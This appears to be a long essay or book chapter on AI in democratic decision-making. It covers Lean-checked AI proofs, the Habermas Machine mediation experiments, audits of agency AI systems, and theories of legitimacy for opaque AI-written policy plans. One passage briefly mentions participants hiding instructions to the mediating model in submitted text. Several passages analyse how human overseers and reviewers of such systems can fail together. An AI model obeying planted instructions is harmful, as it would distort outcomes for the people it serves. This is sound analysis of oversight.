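Persuasion matters much less when a judge can accept a result without weighing anyone's argument. Mathematics is the best example. The proof language Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules from axioms or earlier results, so the author's eloquence makes no difference.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture concerns polyhedra, which are shapes with flat faces in three dimensions or more. Hirsch originally guessed that no two corners of a polyhedron with *n* faces in *d* dimensions are more than *n* − *d* edges apart. A cube has six faces in three dimensions, so its limit is three, which is the number of edges between opposite corners. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a polyhedron that needs 5% more than Hirsch's limit. Mathematicians then asked whether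 some polynomial in *n* and *d*, such as *n*²*d*, would always be enough. The question matters for the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems by moving from corner to corner. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an open online project in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove the polynomial conjecture.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture says that the number of edges needed to travel between any two corners of a polyhedron is bounded by a polynomial in its number of facets. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepted a disproof because it had a Lean certificate, without having looked at the proof. The number of dimensions of the smallest polyhedron that the proof constructs is apparently a 1 followed by ten billion billion zeros. Nobody will ever draw this polyhedron or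 list its corners, but experts can still be confident that the conjecture is false.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a result because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. Friedman believes such results but does not claim to know that they are true without studying them. Lean is still a much better authority than a ministry, because a hostile outsider can run the same check and get the same answer. Running the check can require a powerful computer, however. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's own computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores.

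Lean can check a proof, but it cannot check whether the statement proved is the one people care about. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Xena shows a two-line version in Lean that looks right to most readers but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could have proved that faulty statement. A mistake that made the statement true and easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof and readers might believe it had settled the hard question.

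OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code for their theorems. The Xena blogger found that in around 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Some formal statements are also too long to compare by eye with the theorems they are meant to express. In one formal proof, the definitions needed to understand the theorem take up about 5,600 lines, and the blogger had not met anyone who had carefully checked the hardest ones.

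An explanation can be unreliable even when the statement it accompanies is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system can translate a written proof into Lean code that Lean accepts but that follows a different argument. They give OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, as an example. If members of parliament received a machine-checked calculation with a readable summary, they would likewise have no guarantee that the summary described the calculation.

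### Which parts of a policy allow such checks

Part of the pension bill could have a certificate like Lean's. If the ministry promises that nobody's pension will fall below the legal minimum, a program could prove this for every possible combination of age, wage and career, because the pension rules are formulas. No committee could do this by trying examples. Members would only have to read the promise, but they should do so with Xena's zero in mind. If the formal version covers "every worker with at least one year of contributions", it leaves out people who spent their lives caring for relatives.

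| Part of the plan | What can test it | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic of contributions and payments | A program can recompute every figure | Whether the accounts and population figures are right |
| Consistency with other laws | Software can search for conflicts once somebody has turned the laws into code | Whether the code means what the laws mean |
| Forecasts for the next year or two | Auditors can compare them with what happens and score them | Whether a good record carries over to a new reform |
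| Claim that people can safely work until 68 | No full test before the reform | Whether evidence from other countries applies |
| Division of the cost between roofers and professors | None | Who ought to pay |
| The goal of keeping the fund solvent until 2060 | None | How much today's workers owe to later ones |

The legal row is harder than it looks, because laws contain words such as "reasonable" that people leave vague on purpose. Turning such words into code means choosing a meaning, which is a job for legislators and courts.

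Scoring forecasts requires numerical predictions and time to check them. Parliament could require the system to make probabilistic forecasts of employment, wages and contributions every quarter, and could publish its Brier scores beside those of the finance ministry's economists. After five years, members would know whether to trust its short-term forecasts, but they would still know little about how reliable its forecast for 2060 was.

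Debate can help somewhat in judging claims that nobody has tested. The opposing system might show that the claim about working until 68 rests on one Danish study of office workers, and a member could confirm that by reading a page. But if both systems have sound evidence and still disagree about roofers' health at 75, the judge has no step to check and will have to choose the one that sounds better.

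The questions in the last two rows have no right answer for a debate to reveal. Two systems could still help by arguing for different groups, so that members heard how much a lower retirement age for roofers would cost everyone else. Even with perfect advisers, the members would still have to decide how to divide that cost.

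## AI tools that help citizens and legislators examine proposals

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities published a test of an AI system for groups whose members disagree about a policy, such as a pension reform. The system drafts statements intended to win the whole group's agreement. The researchers called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who argue rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Other researchers want AI to help citizens, courts and legislators understand what a government is proposing.

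### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for groups of about five people who never talk to one another. Each member privately writes a short opinion, averaging about 65 words, on a question such as whether to raise the retirement age. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many statements that the group might accept. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the drafts. The system then chooses a draft by an election, using the predicted rankings as ballots.

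The voting rule has to work even when some drafts are nearly the same. Suppose three members want a later retirement age with an exemption for manual workers, and the first model has written three slightly different versions of this proposal. The other two members prefer a fourth draft, which rejects any rise. If only first choices counted, the three versions might get one vote each, and the fourth draft would win with two. The machine uses a rule that prevents this vote-splitting. Comparing drafts two at a time can prevent it, because each of the three versions beats the fourth draft by three votes to two.

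In the experiments, members then ranked several leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The machine used the criticisms to draft new statements, and the members ranked those too. The members therefore chose the final text by vote, but only from the drafts that the machine showed them.

### What the experiments found

The study had 5,734 adult participants living in the UK. To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six, made one member of each group the mediator, and paid mediators a bonus for every statement of theirs the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but were not professionals, so an experienced mediator might have done better. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings of how fairly the two kinds of statement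 summarised the group's opinions did not differ significantly.

Members preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have favoured a text they had put more work into, so the researchers ran a further test with 245 people who had all written criticisms. Statements from a machine that was given the criticisms still did better than statements from one that was not.

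Groups also moved closer to agreement. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares for and against a position, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. This score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in groups that only read one another's opinions. It seemed to rise when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from good mediation, whether a person or an AI provides it.

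In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, according to an analysis of the texts. Even so, people's views shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers then recruited 200 people who matched the UK population for three weekly online sessions on nine questions, one of which was the retirement age. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion moved in a common direction on five questions, but the retirement age was not one of them, and views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between slanted statements and these shifts, although they could not rule out a modest one.

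These sessions had no expert witnesses, and the machine does not check facts. If all five members of a group wrongly believe that the pension fund has a surplus, the machine may write a popular statement that assumes one. It can help people work out what they want, but not whether a plan will deliver it. In the pension case, it would be most useful before the ministry instructs its AI system, when citizens could agree on conditions that every plan must meet.

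### A statement for a thousand people

Public consultation on technical questions can be very slow. In the United States, patients, doctors and other affected people helped design a better formula for allocating donor kidneys, but the process took 20 years. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* and ask whether a system like the Habermas Machine could consult large numbers of people much faster.

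In a group of five, each member can read the other opinions in a couple of minutes and see whether the statement is fair. A thousand opinions of the same length would total 65,000 words, the length of a short novel. The machine could then attribute to the group a view that nobody holds, and hardly anyone would notice. It could also learn to write bland statements that people approve because they contain so little. The 2026 paper therefore treats large-scale mediation as a problem of scalable oversight.

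One remedy is a second AI system that looks for flaws in the statement. It might report that the statement omits disability benefits, which 40 people mentioned, and a person could confirm this by reading a few of those 40 opinions. As with the AI critics in the previous section, this works only if the second system does not miss the same things as the one that wrote the statement.

The other remedy is to divide the group. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in groups of ten to make ten cluster statements, and then combine the cluster statements into a final text. A resident could compare her table's statement with the ten opinions behind it, her cluster's statement with its ten table statements, and the final text with the ten cluster statements, reading about 30 short texts instead of 1,000.

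However, dividing people into groups can distort the result. If every statement followed the majority, a view could win with the support of six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, which is only 216 people out of 1,000. A worry shared by one person at every table, or 100 people, could disappear in the first round. Revised statements give extra weight to minorities, which should reduce both risks, but Tessler and colleagues present the method as an idea that still needs testing.

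The machine also relies on people writing what they really think. It counts rankings rather than strength of feeling, which makes exaggeration less rewarding. But a member who would accept 67 could still write that any age above 62 is intolerable, hoping to pull the compromise down. Because criticism from the minority has extra influence on the revised statement, members might gain influence by pretending to be an unhappy minority. The 2026 paper does not solve this problem and warns that people may learn to manipulate the machine with repeated use. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) adds that high stakes would tempt people to attack the model directly, for instance by hiding instructions to it in the text they submit. Participants in the experiments had little reason to try either trick, because no law depended on the outcome.

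### The scrutable state

Much of what citizens and legislators need to examine comes from government agencies. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) argues that American courts and Congress have struggled since 1887 to oversee agencies whose work they cannot follow. While the Supreme Court was discussing one technical case, Justice John Paul Stevens said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts and Congress mostly check procedure instead, such as whether the agency kept a record, gave reasons and answered objections.

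Procedure has itself become a burden. The Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to change one number in its standard for fine particles in the air. It processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation, yet a judge still could not easily tell whether the number was right. Caputo wants AI to make the substance of such decisions easy enough to understand that overseers can examine it again. Caputo calls a government that people can understand in this way "scrutable".

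An American agency making a rule must usually publish a draft and respond to significant comments. Under Caputo's plan, an AI system would first explain the draft in plain language, citing the official record for each claim. It would then help people turn complaints into usable comments by asking how the rule affects them and which assumptions they dispute. Finally, it would group the comments by issue. The agency would then treat 50,000 copies of one form letter as a sign of how strongly the public felt, but not as 50,000 separate pieces of evidence.

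Agencies also decide individual cases, such as claims for disability benefits. People whose claims fail often get a standard letter that does not explain why. An AI system could tell a claimant which medical evidence was missing, which jobs the agency thinks she can still do, and how to appeal. Caputo would also let AI help officials decide claims. A court that corrects one of several thousand officials changes little, but a correction to a system they all share improves every later decision. A fault in that system also harms every claimant until someone finds it.

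Congressional staff could ask an AI system which assumptions an agency's case for a rule depends on. Suppose a rule costs $30 billion now and will bring benefits worth $100 billion in thirty years. If the agency discounts future benefits by 3% a year, they are worth about $41 billion today, and the rule looks worthwhile. At 7%, they are worth only about $13 billion, less than the rule costs. A legislator who knows no economics can see that the agency's conclusion depends on how much it values people thirty years from now, and can argue about that.

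This works because someone at the agency chose the discount rate and wrote it down. An opaque plan like the pension bill may have no such choice on record. Caputo accepts that if there are reasons behind an advanced model's decision, they are in internal activity that people cannot yet interpret.

For decisions that rely on AI, Caputo therefore proposes checking the system. A "Model and System Dossier" would record the system's purpose, the data it uses, its test results, any changes to it and who is responsible for it. An agency would have to give notice of any model change that materially affected its decisions, which would make it harder for a minister to alter policy quietly by switching models. Courts would presume that the technical part of a decision was reasonable if the agency had kept the dossier and independent auditors had confirmed that it met set standards.

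Caputo admits that this is mostly procedure again, but hopes that better methods of inspecting a model's internal workings will one day allow more. The proposal fails, Caputo says, if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the systems. Disability claims look promising by this test, because one audit can cover a million similar decisions and auditors can compare the system's answers with cases that people have already settled. The pension bill is a single decision with no settled cases to compare it with, so an audit would cost more and show less.

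### Who controls the helper

An agency that runs its own AI explainer could use it to play up a rule's benefits. Caputo would require the explainer to present credible alternatives and the best arguments for them, and would have an outside body check a sample of its answers. Congress could have its own tool, run by the research and audit offices that already serve it. A parliament could also pay for a separate AI adviser for each opposition party because, unlike a neutral office, those parties would have a motive to find faults.

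| Tool | Who would control it | What a citizen could verify | What happens if it shares the adviser's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's explainer | The agency, with outside checks | Whether the cited page supports the answer | It repeats the error in plainer words |
| Legislature's research tool | Staff who serve all parties | How the result changes under other assumptions, if the tool is public | Staff vary the listed assumptions and miss the faulty one |
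| Opposition party's adviser | The party, which picks the model and instructions | Each specific fault that it names | The party attacks the bill on other grounds |
| Public-interest reviewer | A state auditor or independent body | Its record of finding faults in earlier bills | It clears a faulty bill |
| Citizens' panel's assistant | The panel's organisers | Its sources, and the questions and answers | Voters hear the error from people they trust |

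A citizens' panel could use AI as an expert that is always available. Tessler and colleagues suggest that it could answer questions from documents that people had checked for balance, and help less confident members express their views. They warn that private coaching builds rapport, which increases the risk of manipulation. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, wants organisers to return AI-written summaries to participants for correction before any decision-maker sees them. Participants can correct summaries of their own opinions well because they know what they meant, but they are no better placed than other citizens to correct what the AI told them about a policy area such as pensions.

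The public-interest reviewer is less useful the more errors it shares with the adviser. Suppose members think there is a 30% chance that the bill contains a serious error, and the reviewer finds 70% of such errors and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of an error falls to 11%. If it shares half of the adviser's errors and cannot detect those, it finds only 35% of the total, and finding nothing lowers the chance to 22%. If it shares all of them, the chance stays at 30%, but members will probably feel safer.

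Parliament could estimate the overlap by testing the reviewer on older bills from the same adviser that have since been found faulty, provided the reviewer had not already read about the faults. This test would not measure how well the reviewer finds kinds of error that no person has ever noticed.

### Why the losing side should accept the result

Lazar and Manuali think language models should not be used to settle conflicts between people's interests. The losers of an election have a reason to accept defeat because everyone can understand a majority vote and see who won. If a model decides the outcome, the losers cannot inspect how it reached its decision or rule out bias and tampering. Lazar and Manuali say that procedures for settling these conflicts must be "fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable". They would use language models to help people find, translate and understand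 information, but not in formal decisions.

They also doubt that politics is short of compromise proposals. A group may endorse a statement only because it is vague enough to hide the disagreement. Roofers and professors could support "a fair retirement age that reflects the demands of different jobs" and still favour ages two years apart. An approval rating would not reveal this, but organisers could ask each member what the statement means for a roofer aged 66.

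The 2026 paper answers part of this objection. People can criticise or reject the machine's statements, so if they vote on the final text, the losers have the usual reason to accept it. But the machine still controls which statements are on the ballot, and the 2024 version did nothing to keep its drafts diverse except prevent exact repeats. If it never drafted a statement in favour of an inheritance tax, nobody could vote for that statement, and the group could be in the same position as the parliament that never saw its preferred pension plan. Letting any tenth of the members add a statement would largely solve this.

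Another objection is that the members never meet. Lazar and Manuali suspect that people are more willing to compromise face to face, and *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. Tessler and colleagues agree that something may be lost, but point out that people who write in private may be more honest because nobody is there to judge them.

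### Computations that others can repeat

Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, argues that people should be able to repeat the computations behind a democratic decision. Grossi considers this infeasible for a large language model, which may have trillions of parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output). When the stakes are high, Grossi would prefer a simpler algorithm, even if it performed somewhat worse.

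Suppose that, of 100 people asked about three proposals, 60 approve both A and B and the other 40 approve only C. If a summary has room for two proposals, listing the two most popular would leave out the 40. A simple rule could instead choose the pair that gives as many people as possible at least one proposal they approve. It would pick C with either A or B, and anyone with the list of approvals could check this by counting. But such a rule can't write a new compromise, as the Habermas Machine can.

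Simple methods involve debatable choices too. Polis, an open-source platform that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements, fills in each missing vote with the average for that statement. Grossi points out that this attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. Outsiders can object to this choice because the method is public.

Grossi's objection applies to some parts of the Habermas Machine more than others. Anyone with the rankings can recount the election. How the model predicts those rankings and writes its drafts is opaque, but Tessler and colleagues suggest showing members their predicted rankings so that they can correct mistakes, and members can read a draft and judge whether it expresses what they think. Reading the ministry's pension plan, however, does not show them whether it will work. Grossi's demand is therefore a more serious problem for an AI system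 that advises on policy than for one that mediates.

An outsider with the same model, software and input could in principle rerun the ministry's system and get the same plan. This would show that nobody had tampered with the output, but not that the plan was good.

### Institutions without the staff

Weinberg, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that the technology for large-scale deliberation already exists but democratic institutions are not ready to govern it. They lack staff who understand AI, suitable purchasing rules, the capacity to audit, and a legal framework. They often give up the right to inspect a supplier's algorithms in their contracts, or make poor use of it. There are international norms for monitoring election technology but no established standard for AI tools used in deliberation.

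This is one expert's assessment, and Weinberg does not count how many institutions or contracts fit the description. But Caputo's account of the US government is consistent with it. Federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", while the government has been cutting its expert staff.

Weinberg imagines a city that receives 10,000 comments on a transport plan, 200 of which describe how it would harm one immigrant neighbourhood. An AI summary might group these under a general heading such as "community impact", and an official who read only the summary would not learn of the predicted harm. Weinberg would bar any tool that loses rare views more often than human summarisers do. A city could test a tool for this on a few hundred comments that its staff had already read, but it would need someone on staff who knew how to run the test.

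Private companies also control most of these tools, and the companies' influence begins before any government buys one. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and suggested looking outside the technology industry for other forms of participation. Weinberg wants governments and foundations to pay for open-source platforms that the public can inspect.

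Caputo responds to worries about capacity that AI would often review material that now gets no review at all. Agencies already receive more comments than they can properly read, and Congress has too few staff to keep track of most rules. This is a good argument for tools whose mistakes readers can catch, such as an explainer that cites a page for every answer, but a weaker one for tools that summarise what nobody else will read, because an agency without auditors would not find out when they failed. Parliament would also have to hire its auditors and test its tools well before the pension bill arrived, because three weeks is too short for either.

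## A parliament votes on a plan no human can follow

Suppose a parliament has prepared as well as it can to vote on an AI's plan. It has its own auditors, it has tested its AI tools on old bills, and the country's best engineers and economists have studied the plan for a year. None of them can work out why it should succeed. No parliament is known to have faced such a vote, but philosophers have argued for years about how much the vote would be worth.

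The proposal is a twenty-year plan for energy and tax. An AI system wrote it for the energy ministry, which it has advised for ten years. State auditors have scored 600 of the system's forecasts, mostly of power demand, fuel prices and tax receipts a year ahead, and found 95% of them correct. The ministry's economists were right 80% of the time.

The plan replaces gas power stations with reactors, wind farms and storage. It halves income tax and makes up the money with a levy on electricity used by data centres and automated factories. Households would pay three times the normal price for power on the coldest winter evenings. The system forecasts that bills will be a third lower and emissions close to zero by year twenty.

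The 200 members can vote only Yes or No. They can read every measure, and their staff have confirmed that the measures are legal and that the first year's sums add up. If they vote No, current policy stays in force, bills keep rising a little every year, and the ministry may propose something else. If they vote Yes, they can repeal the plan fairly cheaply until year six, when the last gas stations close. After that, going back would take about a decade.

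### Danaher's argument from opacity

*The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) gives a reason to think that a Yes vote would lack legitimacy even if the plan succeeded. "Algocracy" is Danaher's term for government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. The paper concentrates on opacity and sets aside worries about secret data collection.

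If some political decisions are better than others, and some people are better at finding the good ones, then giving those people power should produce better decisions. Anyone who judges governments by results seems bound to support this. Estlund set out this argument in order to resist it. The same reasoning favours an algorithm with an excellent record. Danaher responds that growing reliance on algorithmic systems threatens legitimacy, because legitimate procedures must let people take part in them and understand them, and this reliance leaves less room for both.

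Amazon's warehouses show how people can come to depend on such a system. Software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so unrelated products sit side by side. Workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything without the software's directions.

Members know the purpose of the energy plan in much the same way. Danaher thinks this is not enough, because a government that respects people as equals may not coerce them on the basis of a general rationale alone. He thinks they must also be able to examine the factors that produce the result, though not every detail. Many levels of understanding lie between those two. Suppose the system reports that without the high winter price the country would need two more reactors. A member can argue about that trade-off, so she is engaging with one of the factors behind the plan. But neither she nor anyone she might ask can confirm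 the figure of two.

Parliament could refuse to use such systems at all. Danaher doubts that this is practical, because the technology is everywhere and people often fail to notice it. Danaher also doubts that it is desirable, because people would lose benefits such as smart electricity grids and software that detects tax evasion. Algorithms may also be fairer than officials with unconscious prejudices, although Danaher warns that they can copy those prejudices. These are better reasons for not rejecting all such systems than for approving any one plan, since parliament can reject the twenty-year plan and still keep its smart grid.

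Danaher then considers four ways of living with the systems.

| Proposal | How it might help | Danaher's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Officials or courts check what the system decides | They may find nothing they can follow. If the law allows only systems that specialists can follow, power passes to the specialists |
| Enhanced minds | Drugs or implants improve memory and reasoning | Modest gains would bring more people up to the level of the best human minds, which cannot follow such systems either |
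| Watching the authorities | Citizens record officials and gather their own data | Recordings do not explain how an algorithm reached its result |
| Personal AI partners | Everyone has a system that interprets the other systems | Users depend on whoever designed it, and may simply defer to it |

The evidence for the last objection comes from chess, where top-ranked players could be poor partners on human-computer teams because they were too inclined to second-guess the computer. Danaher considers physically merging people with machines too speculative to rely on. Combining legal review with enhancement might work, but he is not hopeful that the enhancement will arrive in time.

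Existing governments also have trouble meeting this standard. No one understands both a modern tax code and the economy it affects, and citizens rely on experts for most of it. Danaher replies that this is a compromise people should improve on if they can. But Danaher judges legitimacy by outcomes as well as procedures, and accepts that a gain in one may justify a loss in the other. On that view, the plan's opacity counts heavily against it but doesn't settle how members should vote.

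### Knowing best and having the right to decide

The system's track record does not give it a right to rule. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, points out that even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and the doctor's skill is only a reason to consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. Estlund thinks the justification for that authority must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. This standard excludes people who believe their race should rule others, but includes many who are merely mistaken.

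Estlund's theory requires more than a proper Yes vote, even from a parliament that already has authority. Fairness alone cannot explain why laws bind people, because tossing a coin between two bills would also be fair. Estlund argues that democratic decisions bind even those who think them wrong, partly because the procedure tends to get things right more often than chance would. His model is the jury trial, where the testimony, the cross-examination and the jurors' discussion give a verdict moral force even when it is mistaken.

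Jurors who cannot follow any of the evidence might convict because the prosecution's expert is usually right. Their verdicts might be accurate, but the trial would add nothing to the expert's word. Members who pass the plan because of the system's record are in a similar position. Their debate can still improve the decision about who should pay for cleaner power, but they rely entirely on the system to judge whether the plan will work. A farmer could reasonably refuse to accept the system as an expert on this question, because its 600 forecasts each covered about a year and the plan covers twenty.

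The economist Bryan Caplan objects to Estlund's test. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he writes that "because I know best" is a better answer to the question of who should be boss than "because there are more of us". He thinks Estlund's appeal to what is generally acceptable comes very close to a circular defence of democracy. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund grants that majorities boss people just as experts would, and that some bosses are legitimate. Caplan's point has some force here, because a publicly scored record is better evidence of knowing best than most would-be rulers can offer. But Caplan requires that the boss's claim to know best be accurate, and nobody can yet make that claim accurately about year twenty.

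### Deference and control

In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to blind deference and distinguishes three meanings of the phrase. Deference is informationally blind if people know nothing about the issue, reflectively blind if they have no reason to pick this adviser, and politically blind if they have no reason to expect the decisions to match those they would make themselves with the relevant information. Lafont mainly objects to political blindness. People can govern themselves without understanding technical matters, as long as they have some reason to expect the decisions to match their own interests and values.

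Lafont can accept that members who vote Yes do not know how the plan works, and the system's record of accuracy gives them a good reason to pick it as an adviser. But that record does not show whether the system would weigh colder homes in January against another reactor beside a village as the members would. The system can forecast every consequence correctly and still recommend consequences they would reject.

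Lafont argues that free consent does not solve this, even if people can withdraw it. Citizens who authorise a dictator do not live in a democracy just because they may change their minds later. To make a decision her own, a person has to know what else it commits her to. Suppose the plan raises winter electricity prices because most households can easily use electricity at other times. A member who accepts that reason should also want to help the few who cannot. If the reason is instead that the economy gains more from running factories than from heating bedrooms, she has accepted a principle that also bears on next year's housing bill. Unless she knows the reasoning, she cannot tell which of these she has agreed to.

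The dictator comparison is too harsh, however, because these members have read the text and can see that it triples the price of winter power, whereas people who appoint a dictator accept whatever he decides. Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, argues that there are many reasonable ways of relying on others between those two extremes. Lafont agrees and rejects only blind deference. Members therefore need some evidence of how the system makes trade-offs, and ten years of its advice on smaller matters might supply it.

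Deference also makes a majority harder to interpret. Lafont imagines a proposal that would have won 65% of the vote but wins 80% because uninformed citizens follow a panel's recommendation. Its opponents then look more isolated than they are. If 150 members vote for the energy plan, 70 of them only because of the system's record, just 80 of the 200 members support it on its merits.

As Rost explains, Philip Pettit counts people as dominated whenever someone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere in their lives, even if they are benevolent and never use it. On the day of the vote the system has no such capacity, because parliament can refuse the plan and carry on. By year nine that may have changed. If the reactors run late or uranium doubles in price, somebody has to adjust the plan, and only the system can identify which adjustments would wreck the rest of it. Whoever controls the system,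 whether the ministry or the developer, would then have power over the country's taxes that no voter gave them.

### Three defences of a Yes

The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends a division of labour in which citizens choose the aims of policy and experts work out the means. In *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, he uses this division to challenge Lafont, since citizens are often ignorant of politics and seem to decide on slim grounds. Lafont replies in *Defending Democratic Participation Against Shortcuts* (2020) that self-government requires, at a minimum, that citizens not defer blindly. In *A militant defence of democracy* (2020), Lafont even lets experts make important decisions, provided citizens have first set the priorities. In a pandemic, doctors and economists can describe the choices, but citizens must decide which economic risks are worth taking to save lives.

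Parliament could therefore vote on aims such as reliable power, lower average bills and almost no emissions. But the choice of means can also decide who pays, as the retirement age did in the pension bill. Suppose all households pay the same now, and one plan would cut every bill by 10%. Another would cut bills by 18% in the cities, where 70% of households are, and raise them by 6% in the countryside. The second plan's average cut is 10.8%, so a system told to minimise the average bill would pick it.

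Members could notice this and add a rule against it, because forecasts of bills by region are easy to read. But they cannot write a rule about a trade-off they don't know exists, such as a slightly higher risk of a long blackout in return for cheaper storage. Christiano's own theory of equality adds to the difficulty because, as Rost reports it, institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. Rural households might be treated fairly and be unable to tell.

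The plan is easier to justify under Joseph Raz's theory. In Rost's account, Raz considers an authority legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Members already have reason to keep the power on and cut emissions. If the system's advice serves these goals better than their own judgement, they may follow it without knowing how the system works, as long as they can assess its performance independently.

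Even an excellent forecasting record leaves members of parliament unsure whether the AI system's twenty-year plan is likely to succeed. Suppose the system has a 95% chance of being right each year, and its errors are independent. If the plan works only when the system is right in all twenty years, the chance of success is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the plan can survive two bad years, the chance is about 92%. Someone would have to understand the plan to know which figure is closer to the truth, and nobody does. The record may also overstate the system's skill. If ministers set fuel taxes as it advised, its forecasts of tax receipts may have come true partly for that reason.

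In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) disputes Danaher's argument. Volkov holds that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. Those duties do not seem to bind algorithmic decision-makers in the relevant sense, so critics of rule by algorithm need a new argument.

This argument supports an algorithm that governs better than it supports a parliament that takes an algorithm's advice. Members and ministers are people, with the usual duties to those they tax. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises Seth Lazar's view that the public must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, which opaque systems may make impossible. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* argues that nobody can expect citizens to abide by an algorithm's results if they may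 reasonably reject its standards. On Volkov's own premise, then, a Yes vote is objectionable if a member cannot give a rural pensioner a reason for her winter bill, or if she has nowhere to complain. Parliament can partly fix this without understanding the plan, by giving her a right of appeal and money for heating.

### When safeguards share an assumption

Most of these theories run into trouble at the same point. Rost's explanation is that they assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Citizens can assess a justification only if they can follow it. Pettit's theory requires citizens to be able to tell when interference is arbitrary, and Raz's requires them to be able to judge a record. Rost argues that the assumption went unexamined because it had always held.

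When no human can follow a plan, safeguards that seemed separate weaken together. Suppose a committee, a court and an audit office each miss one bad plan in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one bad plan in a thousand gets past all three, but if they all rely on the same experts, up to one in ten can.

Rost tests an imagined superintelligent authority against six requirements and finds that every version fails four. Better institutions might fix two of the failures, the tendency of its powers to spread and the danger of relying on a single system. Fixing the other two, the lack of public justification and the lack of freedom from domination, would require political theory that does not exist yet.

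A sceptic could object that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail tests designed for human ones. Rost replies that the tests are not rigged, since existing institutions get mixed results and central banks largely pass the accountability test. This is only a partial answer, because people run all those institutions. Rost's better answer is to admit the assumption that rulers are human and ask, for each failure, whether the ruler or the theory is at fault.

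In the energy vote, some safeguards would still work because they do not require anyone to follow the system's reasoning. Auditors can count power cuts, and a court can find that the ministry hid a cheaper plan. Voters can remove members who promised lower bills and did not deliver them, but would find it much harder to tell whether the plan or the price of uranium was to blame.

According to Rost, Robert Dahl objected to guardianship, the idea that those who know best should govern, because nobody could in practice meet its demands for knowledge and virtue, and no identifiable group had shown the necessary competence. The AI system may have the knowledge, at least about electricity demand. The case against letting it govern would then have to rest on virtue, which accurate forecasts do not establish, or on the value of people governing themselves. Dahl's objection therefore weakens somewhat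 as the system improves, while Rost's grows stronger because the gap between the system and its overseers widens.

### Votes that continue while influence drains away

The plan might also weaken voters in a way that has little to do with whether they understand it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish explicit control over the state, such as voting, from the implicit control people have because the state needs them. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and can become less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could have the same effect much more widely. Elections would continue, and politicians would still pass laws but increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

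The energy plan could contribute to this through what is probably its most popular measure, halving income tax and taxing data centres and automated factories instead. The government would then depend less on what citizens earn and more on the companies that own the machines. Even if voters fully understood the tax cut and welcomed it, the next parliament would have less reason to listen to them.

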